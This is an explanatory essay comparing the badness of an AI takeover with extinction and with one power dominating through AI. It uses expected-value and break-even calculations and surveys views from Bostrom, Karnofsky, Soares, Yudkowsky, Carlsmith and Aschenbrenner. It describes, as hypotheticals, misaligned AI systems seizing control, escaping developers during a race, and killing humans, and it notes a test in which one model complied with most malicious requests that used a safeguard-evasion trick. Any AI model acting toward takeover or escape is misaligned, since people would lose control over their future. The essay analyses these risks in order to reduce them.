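# Weighing AI takeover risk against extinction and dominance by one power

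## The outcomes being compared and how to calculate a trade-off

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems that do not share their makers' aims seize control of the world from humans, whether or not any humans survive. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance look for strategies that would make a takeover less likely, such as governments slowing AI development or rival states agreeing to build the most advanced systems together. These strategies usually also affect who ends up controlling advanced AI, when it arrives, and the chance that no intelligence from Earth survives. Anyone choosing among them therefore needs a view on how bad an AI takeover is compared with a permanent dictatorship or extinction, and on how much more risk of one they would accept to reduce the risk of another.

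*Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky 2022) lists questions whose answers could redirect a great deal of money and talent. One is how to value a nearly optimal future compared with a world run by misaligned AI, a future nearly as bad as possible, and the middling futures. Karnofsky argued that a related question, how hard AI is to align, affects what funders should do. If it is very hard, they should push for coordination among developers. If it isn't, they might do better to speed up whichever countries and laboratories seem likely to use the technology wisely. Most of the thinking he had seen on how to value the outcomes came from people who had committed fully to one ethical system and cared about little except the odds of utopia or its opposite. The alternative is to put rough numbers on the outcomes and work out what they imply.

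### The outcomes

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. It is aligned if it does what its overseers intend. This narrow definition leaves open who the overseers are and what they want, so "aligned superintelligence" covers very different futures. The United States and its allies might control it, or China might. Either power bloc (a state, or a group of allied states acting together) could then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else. Rival states might instead share control through an international project, a joint effort to build superintelligence or to hold it back.

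In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a country or the world. This can happen without the AI malfunctioning, since the plotters would want an AI that faithfully carries out orders. The plotters could be inside an American, Chinese or international project, so human takeover overlaps with outcomes defined by which country leads. Anyone who assigns a value to "an American-led future" has to decide whether that value already includes the chance that a few Americans seize the country. If it does, listing human takeover as a separate outcome counts that risk twice.

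In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI takeover from human takeover, and from a quieter possibility in which AI makes the world too complex for humans to understand or steer, without any system seizing power. He then asks what humans would lose in a takeover. One answer is domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. (Power over people can be legitimate, as in an example Bales borrows of an honourable basketball coach who directs a consenting team for its own benefit.) Another is incapacitation, where people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships and build a decent life. Discussions of takeover focus mostly on a third, disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

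These losses can occur separately. Humans might live in comfort for a million years with no say in anything that matters, or they might all be dead within a week. A single number for the value of an AI takeover has to average over both cases, and over whatever the AIs do with the rest of the universe. The calculation also has to account for what the takeover replaces, since Bales notes that removing a cruel dictator is different from ending democratic control.

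Human extinction and the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligence are also different events. Earth-originating intelligence includes humans, their descendants, any AI they build, and any later intelligent species from Earth. If misaligned AI kills every human and continues to operate, Earth-originating intelligence survives. If a virus kills every human before anyone has built AI that can run without them, intelligence is gone for now, but another species might evolve it again. Earth-originating intelligence is permanently extinct only if a disaster leaves no humans, no working AI, and no prospect of a successor species.

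The distinction affects what people work on. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) considers someone who believes that only the survival of human-originating civilisation affects the very long run. That person would have no reason to work on AI alignment, because AIs that killed all humans would still continue the civilisation humans started. MacAskill and Assadi do not hold this view. They also describe the reverse case, in which a superintelligence takes everything but conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a 2025 debate week used the wide category, defining "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and flourish.

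### Bostrom's class of existential risks

Much of this vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later *Existential Risk* (2013) replaces annihilation with "premature extinction". The second half of the definition makes the class so wide because it includes outcomes short of extinction, though only if the loss is permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but that humanity could recover, so it would not meet the definition.

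A human takeover therefore counts as existential only if it leads to lock-in, where rulers, institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. This condition excludes fewer takeovers than it might seem to, because a ruler could use temporary power to gain lasting power. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who at first secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to hold on for twenty more, and during those twenty gets AI that can enforce his rule indefinitely.

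Bostrom sorted existential risks into four types by their outcome. A "bang" is sudden extinction, for example from an accelerator experiment that tips space into a lower-energy state and destroys everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into anything more, perhaps because a world government has permanently stopped technological progress. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly loses whatever was valuable about it. Most of the outcomes compared here are "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. His examples include a flawed superintelligence that takes over and pursues the wrong goals, and a repressive world regime, such as one that a small group sets up by choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. He said that whether this last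 case counts as a shriek depends on the group's values.

AI takeover, permanent human takeover and total extinction therefore all belong to one class. Misaligned AI appears in it twice, because Bostrom also listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. In his example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The machine survives, so if AI counts as Earth-originating intelligence, this is a takeover with human extinction rather than total extinction.

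Putting all of these outcomes together is harmless only if every existential catastrophe is about equally worthless and every future that avoids one is about equally good. In that case, the total probability of existential catastrophe is the only number anyone needs. This assumption fits Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi deny that futures divide so neatly. A society under an all-powerful and immortal dictator could fall anywhere between the best possible and the worst, depending on what the dictator wants. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post of their argument, replied that the rule may be worth keeping as a heuristic even if its strict form is false.

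Treating all existential catastrophes as one class may work for a choice about asteroid detection, but it doesn't help here, because the outcomes being compared all belong to that class. Suppose a strategy lowers the chance of AI takeover by five percentage points and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by the same amount. Total existential risk stays the same, so whether the strategy is a good idea depends on which outcome is worse, and by how much.

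### A scale with extinction at 0

Strategies with uncertain results are usually compared by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a strategy that is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 0.8 or one worth 0.2 has an expected value of 0.5.

Assigning values to the outcomes requires a scale with two fixed points. Here, 0 is the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligence, and 1 is a good jointly governed future, in which rival states share control of aligned superintelligence and things go well. Choosing different fixed points would not change which strategy comes out ahead. An even better future could score 1.3, and a joint project that goes badly would score below 1.

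Valuing an outcome at 0.6 means being indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the good shared future and a 40% chance of extinction. Picturing the gamble is a decent check on a number that somebody has just made up.

Some outcomes may fall below 0. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) calculates the total value of the future by adding up the value of the world at each moment until extinction, so the total can be positive or negative. If most moments are bad, the total is negative and extinction would have been better, because it stops the adding. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which the resources of the whole solar system support a vast number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Human rule would not prevent outcomes below 0. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a world built around the preferences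 of one egoistical person, who had been uploaded to a computer and become all-powerful, could be "worse than worthless".

Negative futures can affect the average even if they are unlikely. Suppose an AI takeover has a 99% chance of leading to a future worth 0.2 and a 1% chance of leading to one worth −50. Its expected value is about −0.3, which is worse than extinction, even though 99% of the time the takeover would turn out better than extinction. It is hard to say whether −50 is a sensible number. MacAskill and Assadi find it implausible that there is any limit to how bad a future can be, and they point out that if there is a fairly low limit to how good one can be, even a minuscule chance of a hellish future makes the expected value of human survival negative.

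The conditional value of an outcome is how good one expects the future to be if that outcome occurs. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) similarly separates "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. A strategy can raise one and lower the other, so judging it requires calculating the net effect.

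### The break-even rule

Take two strategies. Under strategy A, an AI takeover has probability p, and if no takeover happens the future has conditional value vA. Strategy B cuts the probability of takeover by d, to p − d, but the future without a takeover is then worth vB. A takeover is worth t in either case. The expected values are:

EV(A) = p·t + (1 − p)·vA

EV(B) = (p − d)·t + (1 − p + d)·vB

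B is better when EV(B) − EV(A) is above zero. In the subtraction p·t cancels, which leaves:

(1 − p)(vB − vA) + d(vB − t) > 0

Move the first term to the other side, divide by 1 − p, and the condition becomes:

**vA − vB < d(vB − t) / (1 − p)**

The left side is the amount by which strategy B worsens a future without a takeover, and the right side is the largest amount worth accepting.

The reason is easier to see with a hundred imaginary worlds. Let p = 0.4, d = 0.1 and vB = 0.6. Thirty worlds suffer a takeover under either strategy, so they don't affect the comparison. Sixty avoid a takeover under either strategy but are worse off under B. In the remaining ten, only B prevents a takeover. If t = 0.1, each of these ten worlds gains vB − t = 0.5, for a total of 5. Divided among the sixty worlds, that is 0.083 each, the most they can lose before B stops being worthwhile. If t = 0.4, each of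 the ten gains only 0.2, the total is 2, and the acceptable loss drops to 0.033.

| Value of a takeover (t) | Largest acceptable loss (vA − vB) |
| --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

In the last row, a takeover is as good as the future that B would otherwise bring, so preventing one gains nothing and justifies no sacrifice. Above 0.6, B would be worth choosing only if it improved the no-takeover future.

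A higher starting risk p raises the acceptable loss, which may be surprising. If p is 0.8 while d and t stay at 0.1, B still rescues ten worlds, but only twenty would have avoided a takeover anyway. The acceptable loss is therefore 5/20, or 0.25, three times what it was. When takeover is likely, the quality of a future without one matters less because that future is unlikely to happen.

Human takeover enters through vA and vB. Imagine that without any takeover, by AI or by humans, the future is worth 0.72, and that after a human takeover it is worth 0.12. Under strategy A, a human takeover follows in 10% of the cases where AI does not take over, which gives vA = 0.66. Strategy B concentrates control of AI in fewer hands, and the figure goes up to 20%, which gives vB = 0.60. The loss is 0.06. That is a fair price if t = 0.1 and too much if t = 0.4. Two people could agree on every probability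 here, and on how bad dictators are, and still choose opposite strategies because they disagree about what misaligned AIs would do with the world. (Estimates of t are a subject in themselves.)

MacAskill and Assadi use a closely related method that splits an action's effect into two parts. "Existential impact" is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by how good the future would otherwise have been. "Trajectory impact" is the change in how good the future is if catastrophe does not happen, multiplied by the new probability of avoiding it. Their sum agrees with the break-even rule when a catastrophe is worth 0. In the example above, with t = 0, B has an existential impact of 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.066 and a trajectory impact of 0.7 × (−0.06) = −0.042, so it is better by 0.024.

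The paper applies the split to a hypothetical case. Bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk completely, but would lock in more authoritarian control and less moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favours the world government. If the value of the future without the government is set at 1, then p and d are both 0.01, vB is 0.95 and t is 0, and the largest acceptable loss is just under 0.01. The actual loss is 0.05, about five times that limit, so the world government is a bad trade-off.

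The rule assumes that a takeover has the same value under both strategies, which can easily be false. AIs that seize power after ten years of careful safety research might treat humans differently from AIs that escape in the middle of a race. In that case, t needs a separate value for each strategy, and the two expected values have to be compared directly instead of through the inequality derived from them. The values also have to account for extinction. The possibility that AIs take over and then destroy themselves along with everything else moves t towards 0, while the possibility that a war between racing states destroys everything before any takeover lowers vA or vB. More than two strategies can be compared in the same way, by calculating the expected value of each.

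### Whose lives the scale measures

The results depend heavily on whose good is being measured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through the view that only people now alive count. He puts their remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, assuming medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everybody, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. On this view, human extinction scores 0 even if AIs go on to fill the galaxy, so it is no better than total extinction. Delay also matters much more. With 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, over a fifth of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait for the benefits. If such a wait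 is the only drawback of strategy B in the example with p = 0.4 and d = 0.1, it is enough to make B the worse choice. The value of B's no-takeover future falls from 0.6 to about 0.47, a loss of 0.13, while the largest acceptable loss, if a takeover kills everyone, is about 0.08.

If all future beings count, the same ten-year delay matters very little. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10^16 as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives, which is more than a million times the roughly eight billion people now alive. Only lasting outcomes matter much on this scale: who or what ends up in control, what they value, and whether anyone exists at all. Bostrom pointed out how much the two views differ as early as 2002, noting that if "desirable" refers mainly to people now alive, even a smooth transition to an excellent future eighty years away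 would count as an existential disaster. Few people hold either view in its pure form. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper treats concern for existing people as one component of a more plausible mixed view, not as the stance its writer would endorse all things considered. Someone with a mixed view has to calculate the trade-off on both scales and then decide how much weight to give each, when a delay that makes almost no difference on one can reverse the answer on the other.

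## The case for putting the prevention of AI takeover first

If every future that humans control is worth about the same, and an AI takeover is worth far less, the break-even rule implies that reducing takeover risk justifies almost any shift of power among humans. Some of the people who have worried about AI the longest hold roughly this view. They think misaligned AI would create almost nothing of value with the universe's resources, while most humans who gained control of those resources, including rivals, would eventually do something good with them.

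### Caution and competition

Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021, describes two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific research and so set off an explosion of new technology. The "caution" frame focuses on how and when people build such AI, with haste as one of the main dangers. The "competition" frame focuses on who builds it first, since that country or company might make many of the crucial decisions afterwards. People who hold the competition frame often want their preferred country or laboratory to move as fast as possible, which is close to the worst thing to do if the caution frame is right.

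The caution frame rests on Karnofsky's ranking of the ways the transition could go, which puts misaligned AI at the bottom. He ranked "adversarial technological maturity" just above it. In that outcome, coalitions with extremely advanced technology race each other into space, or go to war, because each fears what the others will do, and one person could end up permanently ruling a large part of the galaxy. A negotiated settlement is better, perhaps one that gives each country or person a limited region of space. The best outcome is a long period of reflection, in which the world puts off every irreversible step until people have worked out what they want. He allowed for exceptions to this order, for instance if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

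A ranking doesn't show how far apart its items are. Permanent rule by one person is second from the bottom here, but it could be nearly as bad as misaligned AI or much better, and applying the break-even rule requires knowing which.

Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than preventing an impersonal accident that would hurt everyone, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured country or company can also be much more lucrative and exciting than slowing down. Misaligned AI frightens people less readily than a hostile government does, because it sounds like science fiction.

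These are good reasons to distrust enthusiasm for racing, but they don't affect how bad a rival's victory would be. Karnofsky gave serious weight to both frames and was unsure which was more helpful. The choice depends partly on how hard alignment is, and he cited an informal survey about this sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. Across that range, the break-even rule gives very different limits on how much quality to give up in human-led futures.

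### Soares's classes of outcome

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022) that a future run with the help of aligned superintelligence would be far better than one run by unaided humans. He thought the unaided human future would probably be far better than one run by a random alien species, and that a future run by misaligned AI would be far worse than the alien one. On this view, humanity should eventually build superintelligence, but not in the way it is trying to now.

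Rob Bensinger, who expanded the essay from a shorter draft, asked Soares to sort futures into seven classes. The right-hand column below gives his probability for each class if humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. These probabilities are converted from odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0. Soares described his numbers as rough, unstable and off the cuff.

| Class | Definition | Unaided humans, left alone |
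| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
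| Unconscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | below 0.5% |

Soares doubted that humans without superintelligence would be left alone for long. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them and a 30% chance that misaligned alien-built AI would, which leaves 20% for the column above. He was much less sure what aliens with superintelligence would do. He guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a third that many advanced species are conscious. He thought most of the futures built by the surviving species would be pretty good or "meh".

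Soares placed misaligned AI built by humans in Unconscious Meh. He expected it to kill everyone and then fill the universe with something like microscopic paperclips. He was about 90% confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AI systems at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. On the scale used here, where extinction is 0, this puts a takeover very close to 0. It isn't far below 0, since Soares also gave almost no chance to the worst possible future.

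He ranked aliens above AI because of where their values come from. Evolution selects creatures for leaving descendants over many generations, often in societies where survival depends on others. In humans, that process produced care for children and allies, which people later extended to strangers, and some aliens may have gone through something similar. Developers select AI systems for being good at tasks that seem to require intelligence, so whatever goals a system picks up are less likely to overlap with anything humans care about. He thought rewarding AIs for reproducing in a large enclosure wouldn't fix this, because the differences from biology would still be huge.

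The classes are less useful for comparing one human-led future with another. Weak Utopia covers futures that achieve anywhere from just under 95% of the potential value to far less, since Soares thought that limits on human intelligence would by themselves rule out a huge fraction of it. Two futures in that class could therefore differ greatly in value. He also gave no class probabilities for aligned superintelligence under a dictator or a hostile state. His case of humans with superintelligence assumes that people have solved every problem in aiming it at what "we'd ideally want", and a commenter objected that this makes the outcome good by definition. Another commenter halved the odds of a good outcome, because many groups could each have aligned AI and still follow their short-term incentives to disaster.

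### Shared values on reflection

Even if a future controlled by misaligned AI would be nearly worthless, it hardly matters which humans win only if most humans, given time and help to think, would want broadly similar good things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, made an early argument of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The title is his name for the goal a superintelligence should have, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He argued that the programmers who build it deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built a superintelligence first. He answered that it would make no difference if they hadn't solved alignment. Their AI would cover the solar system in tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as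 a careless university laboratory's AI would cover it in tiny smiling faces, and the university was far more likely to do it first.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the terrorists had solved the technical problem. He reasoned that anyone careful enough to do that might also worry about their own moral mistakes. So his imaginary terrorists, who keep all their beliefs, ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he wouldn't do it. The advice has to be general enough to correct deep errors that people don't know they are making, and each side has to be willing to take it from the other. Yudkowsky thought the terrorists would tell the American to rely on what a wiser version of himself would want, and to include the whole world in the calculation,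 since they couldn't get him to include only Muslims. If the terrorists followed this advice too, both sides would build the same thing.

The two sides in this story agree on a procedure, though their values differ as much as before. Someone replying to a puzzled reader of Soares's post went further, predicting that extrapolating their own values would give the same final answers as extrapolating everybody's, because they expected to want other people's wishes included anyway. Selfish desires would also be satisfied almost at once, since the universe has far more resources than one person could use, and the rest could go to the welfare of other minds.

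If most people would reach similar values after enough reflection, a rival's victory does fairly little lasting harm. The winners might govern badly for decades, but with superintelligent help they would end up with values close to those anyone else would have reached. Misaligned AI could reflect for just as long and never reach those values, because it would start from different ones. How far Chinese and American values differ today is a separate question.

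### Does the argument against AI also condemn humans?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tested this premise in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) by applying the usual case against misaligned AI to humans. That case assumes that value is fragile. If someone specified human values almost perfectly but left out boredom, for example, a powerful AI might replay a single ideal experience for ever. The proposed mechanism is called extremal Goodhart. Two goals can recommend the same actions in ordinary life because the available options are limited. But a powerful optimiser searches far more options, and those that score highest on the slightly wrong goal may be no better than random by the standard of the right one.

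Carlsmith pointed out that this argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be fine with endless repetition of an ideal experience, or with people living in simulations that have no contact with reality. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians would empty it to eliminate suffering. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and two complete egoists disagree about who should get anything that has to be divided.

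The case for putting takeover first therefore depends on values being fragile enough for AI to miss but sturdy enough for rival humans to share. Those claims are consistent, because humans share bodies, genes, brain structures and ways of growing up that AI systems lack. But nobody has shown that these similarities are sufficient, and Carlsmith called convergence between humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He answered the point about selfish desires running out in a similar way, suggesting that if this makes humans safe, perhaps developers could build AI whose desires run out too.

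Even if reflection would lead people to agree, a ruler would still have to choose to reflect. Yudkowsky excluded from his thought experiment anyone who just wants to own the world or who lacks the moral caution to suspect that they are flawed. He said he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. But the people he excluded seem quite likely to win a struggle for absolute power, hence the fear of cruel or selfish rulers.

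Sincere believers have a reason to avoid reflection too. A ruler who suspects that his wiser self would give up his religion or his party's ideology may see that change as a disaster to prevent. Yudkowsky considered letting someone inspect the future an AI had worked out before it went ahead. He said he would advise terrorists building such an AI to set up plenty of safeguards, because he didn't want them to discover that everyone would end up an atheist and be tempted to meddle. He also observed that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A ruler from 1800 with a veto over the future would therefore probably have used it.

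The ruler, or whoever comes next, must also be able to change course. Yudkowsky's proposal provides for this, because the AI would change its rules if it predicted that people would come to hate them. A superintelligence that is aligned only in the narrow sense has no such provision, so it would enforce today's ideology forever if its overseer ordered it to. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* lists some conditions that would help keep correction possible. They include keeping a wide range of futures open, and two that a dictator has reason to dislike: people who are able and motivated to reflect, and public deliberation in which better arguments win.

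Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?* suggests that a very good future might not require everyone to agree on values. It might be enough for some people to hold the right moral view and strike a compromise with everyone else. But they would need something to bargain with, which they could have if several powers checked one another. A single ruler with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to bargain.

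People who put takeover first often reply that now is the wrong time to argue about whose values should guide AI. Carlsmith reports that they compare this to monkeys fighting over a poisoned banana, which kills the winner. Arguing about it may also encourage the race that makes a takeover more likely. The reply is convincing if takeover is the probable result whoever wins. But if the risk is 10%, there is a 90% chance that AI doesn't take over, and then it matters who wins.

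A more modest and more defensible reply is that a rival's values don't have to match one's own, so long as they lead to a much better future than misaligned AI would. Carlsmith accepts that a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, both at leaving people alive and at making the future a nice place to live. But he distrusts any agent with unlimited power, human or AI. People with very different values live together today partly because none of them can impose those values on everyone else, and he thinks alignment is partly a problem of maintaining some such balance of power.

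### When slowing down would let a rival catch up

Some invented numbers show how strong the premise must be for the view to hold. In the earlier example, strategy A leaves a 40% risk of takeover, strategy B cuts it to 30%, and a takeover is worth 0.1. Suppose strategy B is a slowdown and that, if no takeover happens, the home side leads 80% of the time under A but only 50% under B because the rival catches up. If a future led by the home side is worth 0.9, slowing down is the better choice as long as a future led by the rival is worth more than about 0.55.

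Suppose the rival's future is also worth 0.9 if its rulers reflect and act on their conclusions, and 0.2 if they don't. For the slowdown to be worth it, the chance that they do must be at least slightly more than half. That requires much less than near-universal agreement, but no one has established that the chance is that high.

The home side's rulers might not reflect either. If each side has a 50% chance of doing so, both futures are worth 0.55 and it makes no difference which side leads. Slowing down is then clearly better, even though half of all human-led futures go badly. General pessimism about rulers makes preventing a takeover less valuable, since the futures saved are worse. But it isn't a reason to race, because the case for racing depends on believing that one side would be considerably better than the other.

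People who hold this view would most like both sides to slow down together. Karnofsky suggested building trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, an international conference meant to reduce the risk of military conflict. He also suggested resisting hawkish foreign policy, discouraging governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and persuading laboratories to think harder before they publish or scale up their work. If the rival refuses to slow down, the view implies slowing down anyway and risking its victory, provided that this lowers the total risk of takeover. It might not, because a careless rival could catch up and build the misaligned AI itself.

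People who put preventing AI takeover first may therefore sometimes favour speed. Karnofsky noted that someone in the caution frame might want one country to hurry now and win a lead large enough to let it take its time later. The most promising way Soares had heard of to stop dangerous AI from spreading was to use one of the first very capable systems to restrict it. That system would have to be aligned well enough for one limited task, and humanity could then take as long as it needed to solve the harder problem of aiming AI at open-ended goals. If all future beings count, waiting would lose very little. A commenter on his post argued that even five hundred years without AI would give up only a minute share of the resources humans could reach. The same commenter considered helping one state to dominate the world and then steering it towards safety. She thought this would take two incredible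 victories for murky benefits, so it made sense only for someone who was very confident of doom and had nothing better to try.

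## The case for democracies reaching superintelligence first

Slowing down to prevent an AI takeover appeals less to people who think a rival's victory would also be a disaster. Most who argue this want the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China does. Few of them dismiss the risk of takeover, and many think a comfortable democratic lead is the best protection against it.

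### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected superintelligence, working as billions of automated scientists and engineers, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what such a lead would mean in a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no advantage in numbers. But the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

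If a century of progress took place in a decade, a two- or three-year lead in superintelligence would be worth 20 to 30 years of progress, about as much as the coalition's advantage. Aschenbrenner thought a lead that long could be enough to defeat even a nuclear power, because the leader could find the other side's submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors. At the same rate, a six-month lead would be worth only about five years. His claim that a lead of only months might be decisive therefore also depends on AI being able to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The leader might then be able to shut down enemy forces by hacking, before it had built any new weapons.

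He also thought China could win. It had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he expected power supply to limit the largest data centres. He believed security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or even a finished model.

If an authoritarian government reached superintelligence first, Aschenbrenner feared it would rule forever. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a revolt. Robots loyal to one leader would remove that weakness, and AI could question every citizen with a near-perfect lie detector. He favoured democracy because he didn't know what the right values were, and free societies can notice and correct their mistakes. He said his fear of authoritarian rule did not depend on American values being better.

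The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that a large lead would leave time for safety. He thought developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI, to check that they could still control their systems. A country could do that with a two-year lead, but would probably keep going if its lead were only two months. He rejected an early treaty as unstable, since either side could gain a decisive edge by secretly breaking it. He argued that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology.

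### The case since 2025

American officials have adopted the goal of winning, usually for simpler reasons. In July 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI coordinator, said the United States had to win to remain the leading economic and military power (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026). The following year, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and Senator Chris Coons warned about Chinese weapons and cyberattacks (Elgan, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, 2026). Americans could want to win for these reasons even if the distant future would be equally good either way, so the reasons don't show that an American-led future has a higher conditional value.

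Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, has made an argument closer to Aschenbrenner's. Jack Clark (2025), one of its founders, told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably carry authoritarianism with it, whatever its builders wanted. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended limits on selling advanced chips to China as a way to keep democracies at the forefront. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes tightening those limits and stopping Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The company thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

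Such measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that technology companies have used the threat from China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, though it acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe in the threat. A commercial motive is a good reason to check each step of the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

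### Two ways a lead could help

A democratic lead might lower the probability of AI takeover, which would change p in the break-even rule. It might also make the future better if no takeover happens, which would change the rule's value for the no-takeover future.

Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers are less careful, since only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In one American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That test is weak evidence about takeover, because it measures whether models help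 people who want to do harm, which is a different problem from AI pursuing aims of its own.

A user on the forum LessWrong asked why a Chinese win would raise existential risk at all. A government may at some point have to shut down a popular and profitable AI project, and it wasn't obvious to the user that the American government was more likely to do so than the Chinese one. Another participant replied that people who worry about a Chinese win mostly expect China to make worse use of the far future, and aren't claiming that American control makes AI takeover less likely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attributed perhaps two fifths of the harm from a Chinese win to a higher risk of misaligned AI taking over, and three fifths to a worse future if AI didn't take over. He noted that the split was hard to define, because China is more likely to win if the race is close, and a close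 race is itself dangerous.

Another participant had heard the same person give the first reason to one audience and the second to another, and suspected that people often held the view for some other reason and offered whichever justification seemed likely to persuade the listener. Someone else cared more about the United States having time to spend on safety than about the difference between Chinese and American control, but wouldn't have been surprised to reverse that order within six months. So refuting the reason someone gives may not change their mind.

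Invented numbers can reproduce Greenblatt's split. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 30% after an American win and 40% after a Chinese win. A future without takeover is worth 0.8 after an American win and 0.625 after a Chinese win, and a takeover is worth 0.1 in either case. The expected values are then 0.59 and 0.415, so a Chinese win lowers the expected value by 0.175. The extra takeover risk accounts for 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07 of that, or two fifths. The lower value of a future without takeover accounts for 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.625) = 0.105, or three fifths.

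The two harms have different remedies. If an agreement made Chinese developers as careful as American ones, the takeover risk would be 30% whoever won, and the loss from a Chinese win would fall to about 0.12. Racing might prevent a Chinese win altogether, but with a higher takeover risk. With these numbers, an American win would be worse than a Chinese win with a 40% takeover risk if racing pushed the American risk above 55%.

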